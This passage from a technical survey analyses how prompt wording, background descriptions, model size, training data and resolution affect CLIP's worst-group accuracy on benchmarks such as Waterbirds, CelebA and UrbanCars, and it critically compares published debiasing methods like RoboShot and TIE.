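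The wording may matter too. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used "a photo of a landbird in land", which mentions land twice, and "a photo of a waterbird in land", which few people would write in a caption. Setlur and colleagues used more natural phrases, such as "a waterbird in front of forest", and worst-group accuracy fell only from 59.38% to 57.38%. The two groups probably also used different checkpoints, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

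### Averaging over backgrounds

Kim and colleagues used CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and averaged the text embeddings of several descriptions for each class. They compared the benchmark's group names, such as "water", with the keywords from their study of classification errors. In that study, a positive score means that a word is more typical of misclassified images.

| Prompts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
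|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 50.3% | 72.7% | 76.2% | 85.2% |
| With group names | 53.7% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 87.0% |
| With negative-score keywords | 45.4% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 88.0% |
| With positive-score keywords | 61.7% | 76.9% | 80.0% | 87.2% |

The positive-score keywords raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 11 points, compared with 3 for the group names. Kim and colleagues attribute this to finer detail and give "bamboo" as an example of a keyword that works better than "land". But "bamboo" is not among the 20 or so prompts they list for this experiment, which include "in the forest", "with woods", "on a beach" and "on the lake". Some, such as "with a kite" and "in the sunset", don't name a land or water background.

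The keywords therefore differ from the group names in both number and detail, and averaging more prompts may help by itself. The low scores of the negative-score keywords, such as "bird", suggest that adding arbitrary words is not enough. A shifted threshold could still explain part of the gain. If landbirds on water were the worst group, shifting the threshold to favor "landbird" would raise both the worst-group accuracy and the average.

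The method also needs labelled images, because Kim and colleagues derived the keywords from a trained classifier's errors. A user without such images could write down likely settings instead, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

The gain from group names depends heavily on the plain-prompt baseline. Three papers report 49.8%, 53.7% and 55.9% for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with group names, and 35.4%, 50.3% and 36.6% with plain prompts. The scores with group names are within about 6 points of each other, but the gains range from 3 to 19 points. Zhang and Ré's appendix gives 49.8% for plain prompts, which would reduce their gain from 19 points to 6.

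### Inferring the background first

An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, propose a method that first estimates the background and then the class. Let $s_{c,a}$ be the image's similarity to the prompt for class $c$ and background $a$, multiplied by β. The first step gives each background a probability:

$$\hat p(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_c \exp(s_{c,a}/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_c \exp(s_{c,a'}/\tau)}$$

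The second step computes the class probabilities for each background separately and averages them with these weights:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_a \hat p(a \mid x)\, \frac{\exp(s_{c,a})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c',a})}$$

The temperature τ controls how much weight the method gives to its estimate of the background. With τ = 1, the two steps reduce to choosing the class with the largest $\sum_a \exp(s_{c,a})$. If β is 100, the largest term usually dominates this sum, so the method is close to choosing the class of the best-matching prompt. For the mallard above, this gives "waterbird" a probability of only 36%. With a very large τ, both backgrounds count equally, and the probability rises to 56%. An and colleagues found that τ = 3 or 5 usually works better than 1, although the gain on ImageNet was only about 0.1 points.

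They tested the method on Waterbirds with the phrases "on land" and "on water", and again with additional, more specific phrases such as "in forest":

| Model | Class only | "on land" and "on water" | With specific phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.07 / 90.47 | 16.07 / 88.78 | 35.71 / 90.32 |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.28 / 87.34 | 66.07 / 89.80 | 60.33 / 78.60 |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.79 / 87.34 | 16.07 / 82.98 | 41.07 / 85.80 |
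| ViT-L/14 | 44.64 / 90.55 | 44.94 / 86.44 | 61.12 / 87.74 |

With the specific phrases, worst-group accuracy rose by 13 to 20 points for all four models. With only the two general phrases, it rose for ViT-B/32, stayed about the same for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, and fell for ViT-B/16.

These figures appear to come from the training images, not the test images. Eight of the twelve worst-group accuracies are multiples of 1/56, and the training set contains 56 waterbirds on land. Seven of these eight figures are impossible in any group of the standard test set. Using the training images doesn't give a zero-shot model an unfair advantage, but with only 56 images in the group, the scores are imprecise. The drop for ViT-B/16 is six photographs, from 15 correct to 9, and the gain for ResNet-50 is 11 photographs.

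The digits also help identify the worst group for ViT-L/14. Its accuracies of 44.94% and 61.12% don't fit either of the groups with an unusual background, so given the averages, the worst group must be waterbirds on water. With the background named in the prompt, this model still tends to output "landbird" even when the background favours the correct class, so a better threshold might help it more than a better description.

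On CelebA, An and colleagues added gender first, then age and race:

| Model | Class only | Gender | Gender and age | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.9 / 81.1 | 80.4 / 85.1 | 85.0 / 87.7 | 82.5 / 85.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 / 80.7 | 76.7 / 79.9 | 78.1 / 82.8 | 75.9 / 82.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.0 / 75.2 | 65.1 / 75.3 | 65.5 / 75.8 | 69.2 / 77.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 77.4 / 87.0 | 74.3 / 80.3 | 79.1 / 82.3 | 80.8 / 83.0 |

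Prompts that mentioned both gender and age beat the plain prompt for every model. Adding race helped two models and hurt the other two. The evaluator therefore has to choose which attributes to mention, and the benchmark doesn't show in advance which combination is best.

The result also depends on the wording of the attribute in the prompt. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran PerceptionCLIP with ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds and changed only the template for the background. Worst-group accuracy was 59.78% with "A photo with a spurious feature, ..." and 23.37% with the background label alone. Plain prompts scored 41.37%, so the template determined whether the method raised or lowered accuracy by 18 points. Chance can't explain the 36-point difference between templates, even if these scores also come from the training set, where they would correspond to 110 and 43 of the 184 landbirds on water.

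People would not use the better template in a caption, so natural wording is evidently not a reliable guide to how well a template works. An and colleagues name sensitivity to text descriptions as a limitation of their method and try to reduce it by averaging several descriptions of each attribute value.

### General and specific background words

"Land" and "water" cover many different scenes, and the Waterbirds backgrounds show only a few of them. In PerceptionCLIP's results, three of the four models did better with specific words, but ViT-B/32 did better with the general ones. Specific words also did better in Dai and Joshi's experiment on image embeddings.

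Hasanebrahimi and colleagues varied the words more systematically, but within their own repair method. The method uses the words to sort reference images by background, and the class prompts are separate. With ViT-L/14 and three templates, they obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Background words | Worst group |
|---|---|
| "fluid" and "ground" | 67.4% to 68.7% |
| "water" and "land" | 79.8% to 82.1% |
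| Five specific terms each, such as "lake water" and "forest land" | 80.1% to 80.4% |

Words that were too general lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but terms more specific than "water" and "land" made little difference. This result may not hold for plain group prompts, because sorting photographs by background is easier than making the background cancel between two classes. Users writing their own prompts could reasonably try scenes that occur in the photographs, such as "reeds" or "a harbour", and include the general words for comparison.

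### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

Setlur and colleagues tested two additions to the class prompt: naming the attribute, and asking the model to ignore it.

| Prompt | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 59.38 / 91.97 | 77.69 / 81.11 |
| Class, with an instruction to ignore the attribute | 61.37 / 92.58 | 86.73 / 90.28 |
| Class and attribute | 57.38 / 88.15 | 78.54 / 83.11 |

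They conclude that neither addition substantially changes worst-group accuracy. That conclusion is reasonable for Waterbirds, where the differences are about 2 points. The last row may understate class accuracy, since it seems to count a prediction as correct only if both the class and the attribute are right.

On CelebA, however, the instruction raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points. CLIP's text encoder was trained to match captions with images, not to follow instructions, and the added words are the same for both classes, so they probably act like a change of template. With the plain prompt, the worst group consisted of non-blond people, who make up 87% of the test images. Both worst-group and average accuracy rose, as would happen if the new wording made the model less likely to predict "blond".

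This explanation is a conjecture, and it is hard to check because Setlur and colleagues don't give the wording of the instruction for CLIP. They also describe CelebA with class and attribute reversed, so it is unclear whether the instruction was to ignore gender or hair colour.

They do give the wording for CivilComments, a text benchmark where a language model judges whether comments are toxic. The prompt without the extra instruction already asked the model to ignore religion, race and gender. The other version added that the model "is not biased" by them, in slightly different words, and worst-group accuracy fell from 59.3% to 52.8%. The comparison therefore tests a stronger instruction against a weaker one.

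### How far the explanation has been tested

The best test of whether the description has to be accurate comes from An and colleagues. They altered ImageNet photographs in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or blurring them, and added a phrase about the alteration to every class prompt. The table shows the average change in accuracy:

| Added text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct description | +1.16 points |
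| Description inferred by CLIP | +1.17 points |
| Wrong description | +0.57 points |
| Random letters and digits | +0.64 points |

About half of the gain comes from adding any text, even a meaningless string. An accurate description adds roughly another half point. This supports the idea that the description's accuracy matters, but the effect is small. Also, blur and rotation are not linked to particular classes the way water is linked to ducks.

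For backgrounds, An and colleagues rely on saliency maps, which in their examples cover more of the animal when the prompt names the correct background. They suspect that naming the background reduces its influence on the match, but a saliency map cannot establish this.

Waterbirds could test this directly because the background of every image is known. The evaluator could add the correct background, the opposite background, or a neutral phrase of similar length to both class prompts, and choose the best threshold for each version on validation images. If an accurate description cancels the background's effect, a water background should increase the share of images labelled "waterbird" less with the correct description than with the neutral phrase. If the increase is the same for both, the gains reported for background prompts more likely come from shifted thresholds or from averaging more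 text.

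## Choosing a model: size, training data and resolution

A user who has settled on class names and templates still has hundreds of public checkpoints to choose from. Users usually choose a model with high ImageNet accuracy, which is often a large one. Published results differ on whether such a model also has higher worst-group accuracy.

### The study of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing nearly every model in OpenCLIP, a public repository of CLIP-style models. Their 194 checkpoints belong to 16 families and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. For each checkpoint, they measured ImageNet accuracy with the usual 80 templates, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars with the lists of hair colours and car types described earlier.

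They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in the two orderings, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

with $n = 194$. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
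|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training-set size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models are clearly more accurate on ImageNet, but parameter count is almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues explain this by the number of spurious attributes, which is one in CelebA and two in UrbanCars. Comparing two benchmarks can't establish that, because they also differ in subject, prompts and how natural their images are. The model properties in the table are also correlated, since newer models tend to be larger, use smaller patches and have better training data.

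A breakdown of the UrbanCars images gives a more detailed picture:

| UrbanCars images | Correlation of accuracy with model size | With training-set size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at exploiting context. But the correlation with size hardly falls when only the background conflicts, so the table gives little evidence that larger models rely more on backgrounds.

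All four correlations with size are also higher than the 0.05 for the worst group. An offset towards one class could explain this. The rows appear to combine urban and country cars, so a model that favours one class loses accuracy on one kind of car and gains it on the other, while its worst group gets worse. This works only if the worst-group scores separate the two classes, which is uncertain because nearly all the published scores are multiples of 0.4%. That fits groups of 250 images, not the usual 125, so either the test set was larger or the two classes were merged.

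### Changing only the model's size

To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of checkpoints, each sharing a family, training data, resolution and patch size. These sets contain 26 pairs. On average, the larger model in a pair scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. It scored higher in 25 of the pairs on ImageNet, 10 on CelebA and 12 on UrbanCars.

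The averages hide enormous variation, as three of the sets show:

| Family and training data | Sizes, in increasing order | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 224 pixels | L, H, bigG | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B, 256 pixels | B, L, gopt | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |

The H model is the worst in the first set and the best in the second. Differences of 20 to 48 points are far too large to be sampling error, but their direction isn't consistent.

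The average loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence that scaling does harm. The 26 comparisons reuse 29 checkpoints, so they are not independent. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set gives 11 differences, which average −10.8 points with a standard error of 5.5. Even that overstates the evidence, since five of the 11 sets come from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained on the same data.

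Those five sets account for the whole loss. Their nine comparisons average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. In all five, the L model scores lower than the smaller B model. The result may therefore reflect something about the L models in these families more than a general effect of size.

On CelebA, most differences are too small to matter. Sarridis and colleagues write that the worst group is typically blond men, but 16 of the 29 CelebA scores in this comparison don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 180, the number of blond men. For those scores, the worst group must be a different one, as it was for many of the earlier baselines.

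The overall correlation of 0.48 between size and CelebA accuracy is compatible with an average change near zero in the matched sets. Those sets contain only models of size B or larger, trained on at least a billion pairs. The correlation may come from weaker models outside the sets, or from the better data that larger models are often trained on.

### The amount and the curation of training data

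Sarridis and colleagues regard training data as the most reliable predictor of worst-group accuracy. Some of their averages by dataset are:

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| WebLI-10B | 75.9% | 84.7% | 63.2% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
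| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| OpenAI-400M | 65.2% | 70.6% | 48.7% |
| CommonPool-13M | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |

A data filtering network (DFN) is a model that scores image-text pairs so that only the best are kept. To show the effect of curation, the paper highlights the 25-point difference on UrbanCars between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B, which it describes as unfiltered. It attributes the whole difference to curation, but other results make that doubtful. DFNDR-2B combines filtering with "dataset reinforcement", which adds the outputs of other models to the training data. DFN-2B, which uses filtering alone, averages 62.8%, about the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated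 but scores lower than CommonCrawl-2.5B.

CommonPool and DataComp are a closer comparison, because DataComp consists of filtered subsets of CommonPool. At one billion pairs, training on the filtered data gives a score 28 points higher on CelebA but the same score on UrbanCars.

All these averages also mix architectures. For example, the row for another dataset, MetaCLIP-5.4B, is identical to the row for the PE family of models, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the data or the architecture produced the result. Comparing checkpoints with the same architecture helps. These are UrbanCars worst-group accuracies:

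| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-400M | 29.6% | 51.2% |
| LAION-400M | 52.0% | 66.4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 70.4% | 61.2% |
| LAION-2B | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2% | 70.8% |

Scores for the same architecture differ by up to 41 points, except for ViT-H/14, where they range from 26.8% with CommonCrawl-2.5B to 84.8% with DFN-5B. The training data, or something else about the training run, therefore matters. No single dataset is best for every architecture. DataComp-1B ranks first with ViT-B/32 but second to last with ViT-B/16.

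The evidence that more training data improves accuracy depends on the smallest datasets. Across the 19 dataset averages that Sarridis and colleagues report, the rank correlation between dataset size and UrbanCars accuracy is about 0.63, but it is only 0.09 among the 12 datasets with at least a billion pairs. More data therefore seems to help up to roughly a billion pairs, and there is little sign of a benefit beyond that. Few users would consider models trained on the smallest datasets, since those trained on CommonPool-13M recognise only 4% of ImageNet photographs.

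Dataset size is also different from the amount of training, because a model can process the same pair many times. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) found that average accuracy improves consistently when model size, dataset size and the number of samples processed all grow together. When training stopped after 3 or 13 billion samples, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 did no better, and sometimes worse, with a dataset of two billion pairs than with one of 400 million. The correlations for the 194 models don't account for the number of samples processed.

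### Patch size and resolution

A vision transformer cuts an image of width $r$ into $(r/p)^2$ patches of width $p$. A 224-pixel image gives 49 patches at $p = 32$ and 196 at $p = 16$, so smaller patches give the model finer detail but require more computation.

In seven matched pairs, increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points and raised it on CelebA by an average of 1.6. UrbanCars accuracy rose in only one pair, which was trained on DataComp-1B. That was also the only pair where the larger patches gave higher ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that its two checkpoints differ in more than patch size.

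In the other six pairs of models, larger patches lowered worst-group accuracy by 14 to 22 points when the models were trained on 400 million image-text pairs, but by less than two points when they were trained on two billion or more. Patch size may therefore matter mainly for models with less training data, although six pairs of models are too few to be sure.

Higher resolution raised UrbanCars accuracy by 3.4 points on average over 25 comparisons and left CelebA accuracy almost unchanged (−0.3 points). Individual results varied much more. Going from 224 to 378 pixels raised the UrbanCars accuracy of MetaCLIP2 ViT-H/14 from 46.1% to 76.8%, but lowered that of the larger MetaCLIP2 ViT-bigG/14 from 52.0% to 31.2%.

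*Concept Regions Matter* provides a check on another benchmark, COVAR. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different backgrounds, and the researchers tested 18 CLIP variants on the results. They attributed an error to the background if the regions that mattered most for the prediction lay mainly there. Multiplying the error rate by the share of errors attributed to the background gives the last column:

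| Model and training data | Accuracy | Errors attributed to background | As a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
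| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |

Larger models trained on LAION-2B are slightly more accurate than smaller ones but make about as many background errors. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, those with smaller patches make fewer background errors, but this is not true of OpenAI's models, so the paper's statement that smaller patches help consistently is too strong.

### Models that do well on both benchmarks

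Only six of the 194 models are among the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. If the two rankings were unrelated, about two would be expected.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M/14, 384 pixels | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 83.4% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| SigLIP SO400M/14, 378 pixels | 83.1% | 88.3% | 81.6% |
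| SigLIP SO400M/16, multilingual | 81.5% | 87.8% | 80.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 80.1% | 87.6% | 78.4% |

Four of the six models belong to the SigLIP families, but two L models from the same families score below 37% on UrbanCars. The six were selected as the best of 194 models on the same test images, so they would probably score slightly lower on new images.

Sarridis and colleagues also list seven models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. This is a poor shortlist for worst-group accuracy, because high ImageNet and CelebA scores are enough to get on it. One of the seven models scores only 48.8% on UrbanCars.

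### Would other prompts change the ranking?

Sarridis and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 80 ImageNet templates. The correlations with model size were 0.68 for ImageNet, 0.49 for CelebA and 0.19 for UrbanCars. The correlations with training-set size were 0.53, 0.52 and 0.49, in the same order. The overall pattern is the same, except that model size now correlates weakly on UrbanCars.

This check varies the templates, but class names can matter more. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) matched each UrbanCars image to the closest car model name from Stanford Cars and output that model's class. With this method, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reached 87.2% worst-group accuracy and its ResNet-50 reached 64.8%. In the study of 194 models, checkpoints trained on OpenAI's data average 48.7%.

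On Waterbirds, the same procedure with species names gave 83.6% for ViT-L/14. Papers that used "waterbird" and "landbird" instead, probably with the same checkpoint, reported 26% to 40%. A ranking of models made with one set of class names may therefore not hold for another.

### The findings from 2024

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about size. Setlur and colleagues reported that scaling up the model and its training data does not close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Their plot covers ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Scaling helped when they trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings with group labels, so the larger models' embeddings contained more usable information than could be extracted with the prompts.

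Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models have a smaller accuracy gap between the easy and hard photographs in CounterAnimal. The last column below shows the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
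| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI-400M | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
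| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Among the LAION-2B models, the drop shrinks by almost half from the smallest to the largest. For ViT-L/14, changing the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduces the drop by less than two points, while changing it to DataComp-1B or DFN-2B reduces the drop by about seven or eight. Wang and colleagues conclude that model size and data quality help but data quantity alone does not.

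However, larger models make fewer errors on both easy and hard photographs, and their error rate on the hard ones stays about 1.9 times as high. Part of the smaller drop therefore reflects higher overall accuracy. On the bell-curve scale used earlier, the shift between easy and hard photographs shrinks from 0.54 to 0.42 standard deviations, so some of the improvement remains. Wang and colleagues also report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for accuracy on the easy photographs.

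They found ImageNet-trained classifiers more robust than CLIP, but the gap depends on which models are compared. The ResNet-50 and the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 have almost the same accuracy on both groups, and ConvNeXt-L beats the DataComp-1B ViT-L/14 by less than two points on hard photographs. Besides the bias in the choice of photographs discussed earlier, the comparison favors the ImageNet classifiers because they were trained on exactly these classes.

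The background does not account for the whole drop either. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the animal, placed it on grey and enlarged it. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the drop between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The drop hardly changed for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. These two models' remaining errors on hard photographs may therefore come mostly from poses, viewpoints or similar species.

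*Concept Regions Matter* attributes even less to the background. A ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of easy photographs and 46.6% of hard ones. The background accounted for 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. The method probably misses errors where the model uses the animal but the background changes its answer.

### Why the studies disagree

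| Benchmark | Measure | Larger models | More data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average minus worst group | No improvement | No improvement | Not tested separately |
| CounterAnimal | Easy minus hard | Smaller drop | Little change | Smaller drop |
| CelebA | Worst group | Better overall, but not in matched sets | Better | Often better |
| UrbanCars | Worst group | No consistent effect | Better, up to about a billion pairs | Depends on the dataset |

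In these studies, adding more data of the same kind does not reliably improve the worst-group accuracy of large models. Both studies that tested curation found some benefit. The results conflict mainly on model size, and the LAION-2B models show how much of that conflict comes from the choice of benchmark. The Waterbirds figures are from Peng and colleagues, and the g model is presumably the one Wang and colleagues call ViT-G/14.

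| LAION-2B model | ImageNet accuracy | CounterAnimal, hard | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 66.3% | 83.3% | 72.8% | 52.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 48.8% | 41.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.5% | 73.3% | 78.9% | 70.0% | – |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 78.4% | – |

ViT-H/14 beats ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, CounterAnimal and CelebA, but is 24 points worse on UrbanCars and 11 points worse on Waterbirds. Differences in the pool of models can't explain why the ranking changes, because the same two models are compared on each dataset.

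A likely reason is the number of classes. On CounterAnimal, the model chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes and the score is averaged over 45 animals, so offsets for individual classes partly cancel. On UrbanCars and Waterbirds, a single offset between two classes can make a group's accuracy very low. ViT-H/14 scored low on Waterbirds largely because of its offset towards "landbird".

Dreyer and colleagues measured how reliably images of the true class score higher than misleading images, which does not depend on any threshold. Larger CLIP models did consistently better on this measure. This fits the idea that larger models are better at distinguishing images, while the threshold between two prompts is still left to chance.

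An unchanged gap between average and worst-group accuracy doesn't show that the worst group failed to improve, since both may have risen by five points. A small drop in accuracy can also come from a poor model. LLaVA-1.5 loses only 10 points on CounterAnimal but recognises just 30% of the animals in the hard photographs, even when choosing among 20 labels.

The two studies disagree about data quantity because they tested different pools of models. Wang and colleagues mainly compared datasets of 400 million pairs or more, while Sarridis and colleagues included much smaller ones. The studies agree where they overlap: for a ViT-B/16, going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the CounterAnimal drop by 0.9 points and raised UrbanCars worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points.

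Which training data works better depends on the benchmark. With a ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data gives a smaller CounterAnimal drop than LAION-2B (16.5 points against 20.0) but a much lower UrbanCars score (51.2% against 67.2%).

### What ImageNet accuracy tells a user

Across the 194 models, ImageNet accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.68 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.27 on UrbanCars. It is useful for ruling out weak models. The LAION-2B results suggest that it also predicts accuracy on unusual backgrounds when the task resembles ImageNet.

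ImageNet accuracy can't rank the strongest candidates for a task with two similar classes. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% in their worst UrbanCars group. In the matched comparisons of size, the larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy 25 times, but it also had higher worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in only 11 of those.

Someone sorting wildlife photographs should test three or four checkpoints with different training data rather than several sizes of one family. SigLIP2 B/16 is a good one to include because it is small and did well on both bias benchmarks. Each checkpoint should get the same class names and its own threshold, chosen on validation images, so that an offset in the scores doesn't determine which checkpoint looks best. A user without labelled images could start with the ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, which did well on CelebA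 and UrbanCars and recognised 79% of the animals in CounterAnimal's hard photographs.

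## Judging a claimed improvement

Many papers report that a new method raises CLIP's worst-group accuracy without retraining the model, in one case by 51 points on Waterbirds. Before relying on such a figure, a reader should check what information the method used and whether anyone else has reproduced the result.

### What the methods change and what they need

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboShot, which first asks a language model for misleading and genuine differences between the classes. The text encoder turns each pair of answers, such as "water background" and "land background", into a direction in the embedding space. RoboShot then removes the misleading directions from the image embedding and doubles the embedding's component along the genuine ones.

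TIE, by Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, shifts the image embedding $h$ away from the background:

$$h' = h - \lambda_a v_a$$

Here $v_a$ is the unit-length text embedding of a prompt for the image's background, such as "a photo with a land background". The constant $\lambda_a$ is the average of $h \cdot v_a$ over images with that background. TIE requires the true background of every test image, while a variant called TIE* uses CLIP to infer it.

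DAT, by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, compares each test image with labelled reference images from every group. It measures how isolated the image is from each group's references and lowers the image's similarity to that group's prompt accordingly. A variant, DAT*, infers the backgrounds of the reference images but still uses their class labels.

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) takes a word for the part of the image that matters, such as "bird". An object detector and a segmentation model locate the bird, and SegDebias alters the rest of the image until it is equally similar to all class prompts. CLIP then classifies the altered image, with the bird unchanged.

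| Method | What the user supplies | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Task description, language model | None |
| TIE | Background prompts, images for setting λ | Background of every test image |
| TIE* | Background prompts, images for setting λ | None |
| DAT | Group prompts, reference images | Class and background of each reference image |
| DAT* | Group and background prompts, reference images | Class of each reference image |
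| SegDebias | Word for the object, detector, segmentation model | None |

With two classes, TIE is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each background. If $d$ is again the difference between the two prompt embeddings, the score changes from $s = h \cdot d$ to

$$s' = s - \lambda_a\,(v_a \cdot d)$$

TIE applies the same correction to every image with background $a$, so it cannot change how the model ranks two birds in front of the same kind of scenery. The size and even the sign of the correction depend on the wording of the prompts. If the land prompt is closer to the waterbird prompt, as Dai and Joshi's results implied for "a photo of land", TIE would push waterbirds on land further towards "landbird".

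### The same method in different papers

*SAGE* includes its own runs of RoboShot and TIE*. The table compares them with the results reported by each method's authors. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, first with plain prompts, then with the method.

| Method and model | The method's authors | *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|
| RoboShot, ViT-B/32 | 27.9% → 54.4% | 27.5% → 39.3% |
| RoboShot, ViT-L/14 | 27.3% → 45.2% | 27.6% → 48.1% |
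| RoboShot, ALIGN | 50.3% → 41.0% | 50.0% → 38.3% |
| RoboShot, AltCLIP | 35.8% → 54.8% | 37.2% → 54.2% |
| TIE*, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% → 61.2% | 27.5% → 55.8% |
| TIE*, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% → 61.6% | 27.6% → 39.1% |
| TIE*, ResNet-50 | 35.4% → 34.1% | 41.0% → 34.1% |
| TIE*, ALIGN | 47.5% → 52.5% | 50.0% → 42.2% |

Three of the four RoboShot results agree to within about three points. The language model may explain the exception, ViT-B/32. Adila and colleagues obtained 54.4% with ChatGPT's answers but only 32.4% to 39.9% with those of three weaker models, a range that includes the 39.3% in *SAGE*. They write that RoboShot still beats plain prompts with weaker language models, but this is true in only six of twelve comparisons across their four image benchmarks, including all three on Waterbirds.

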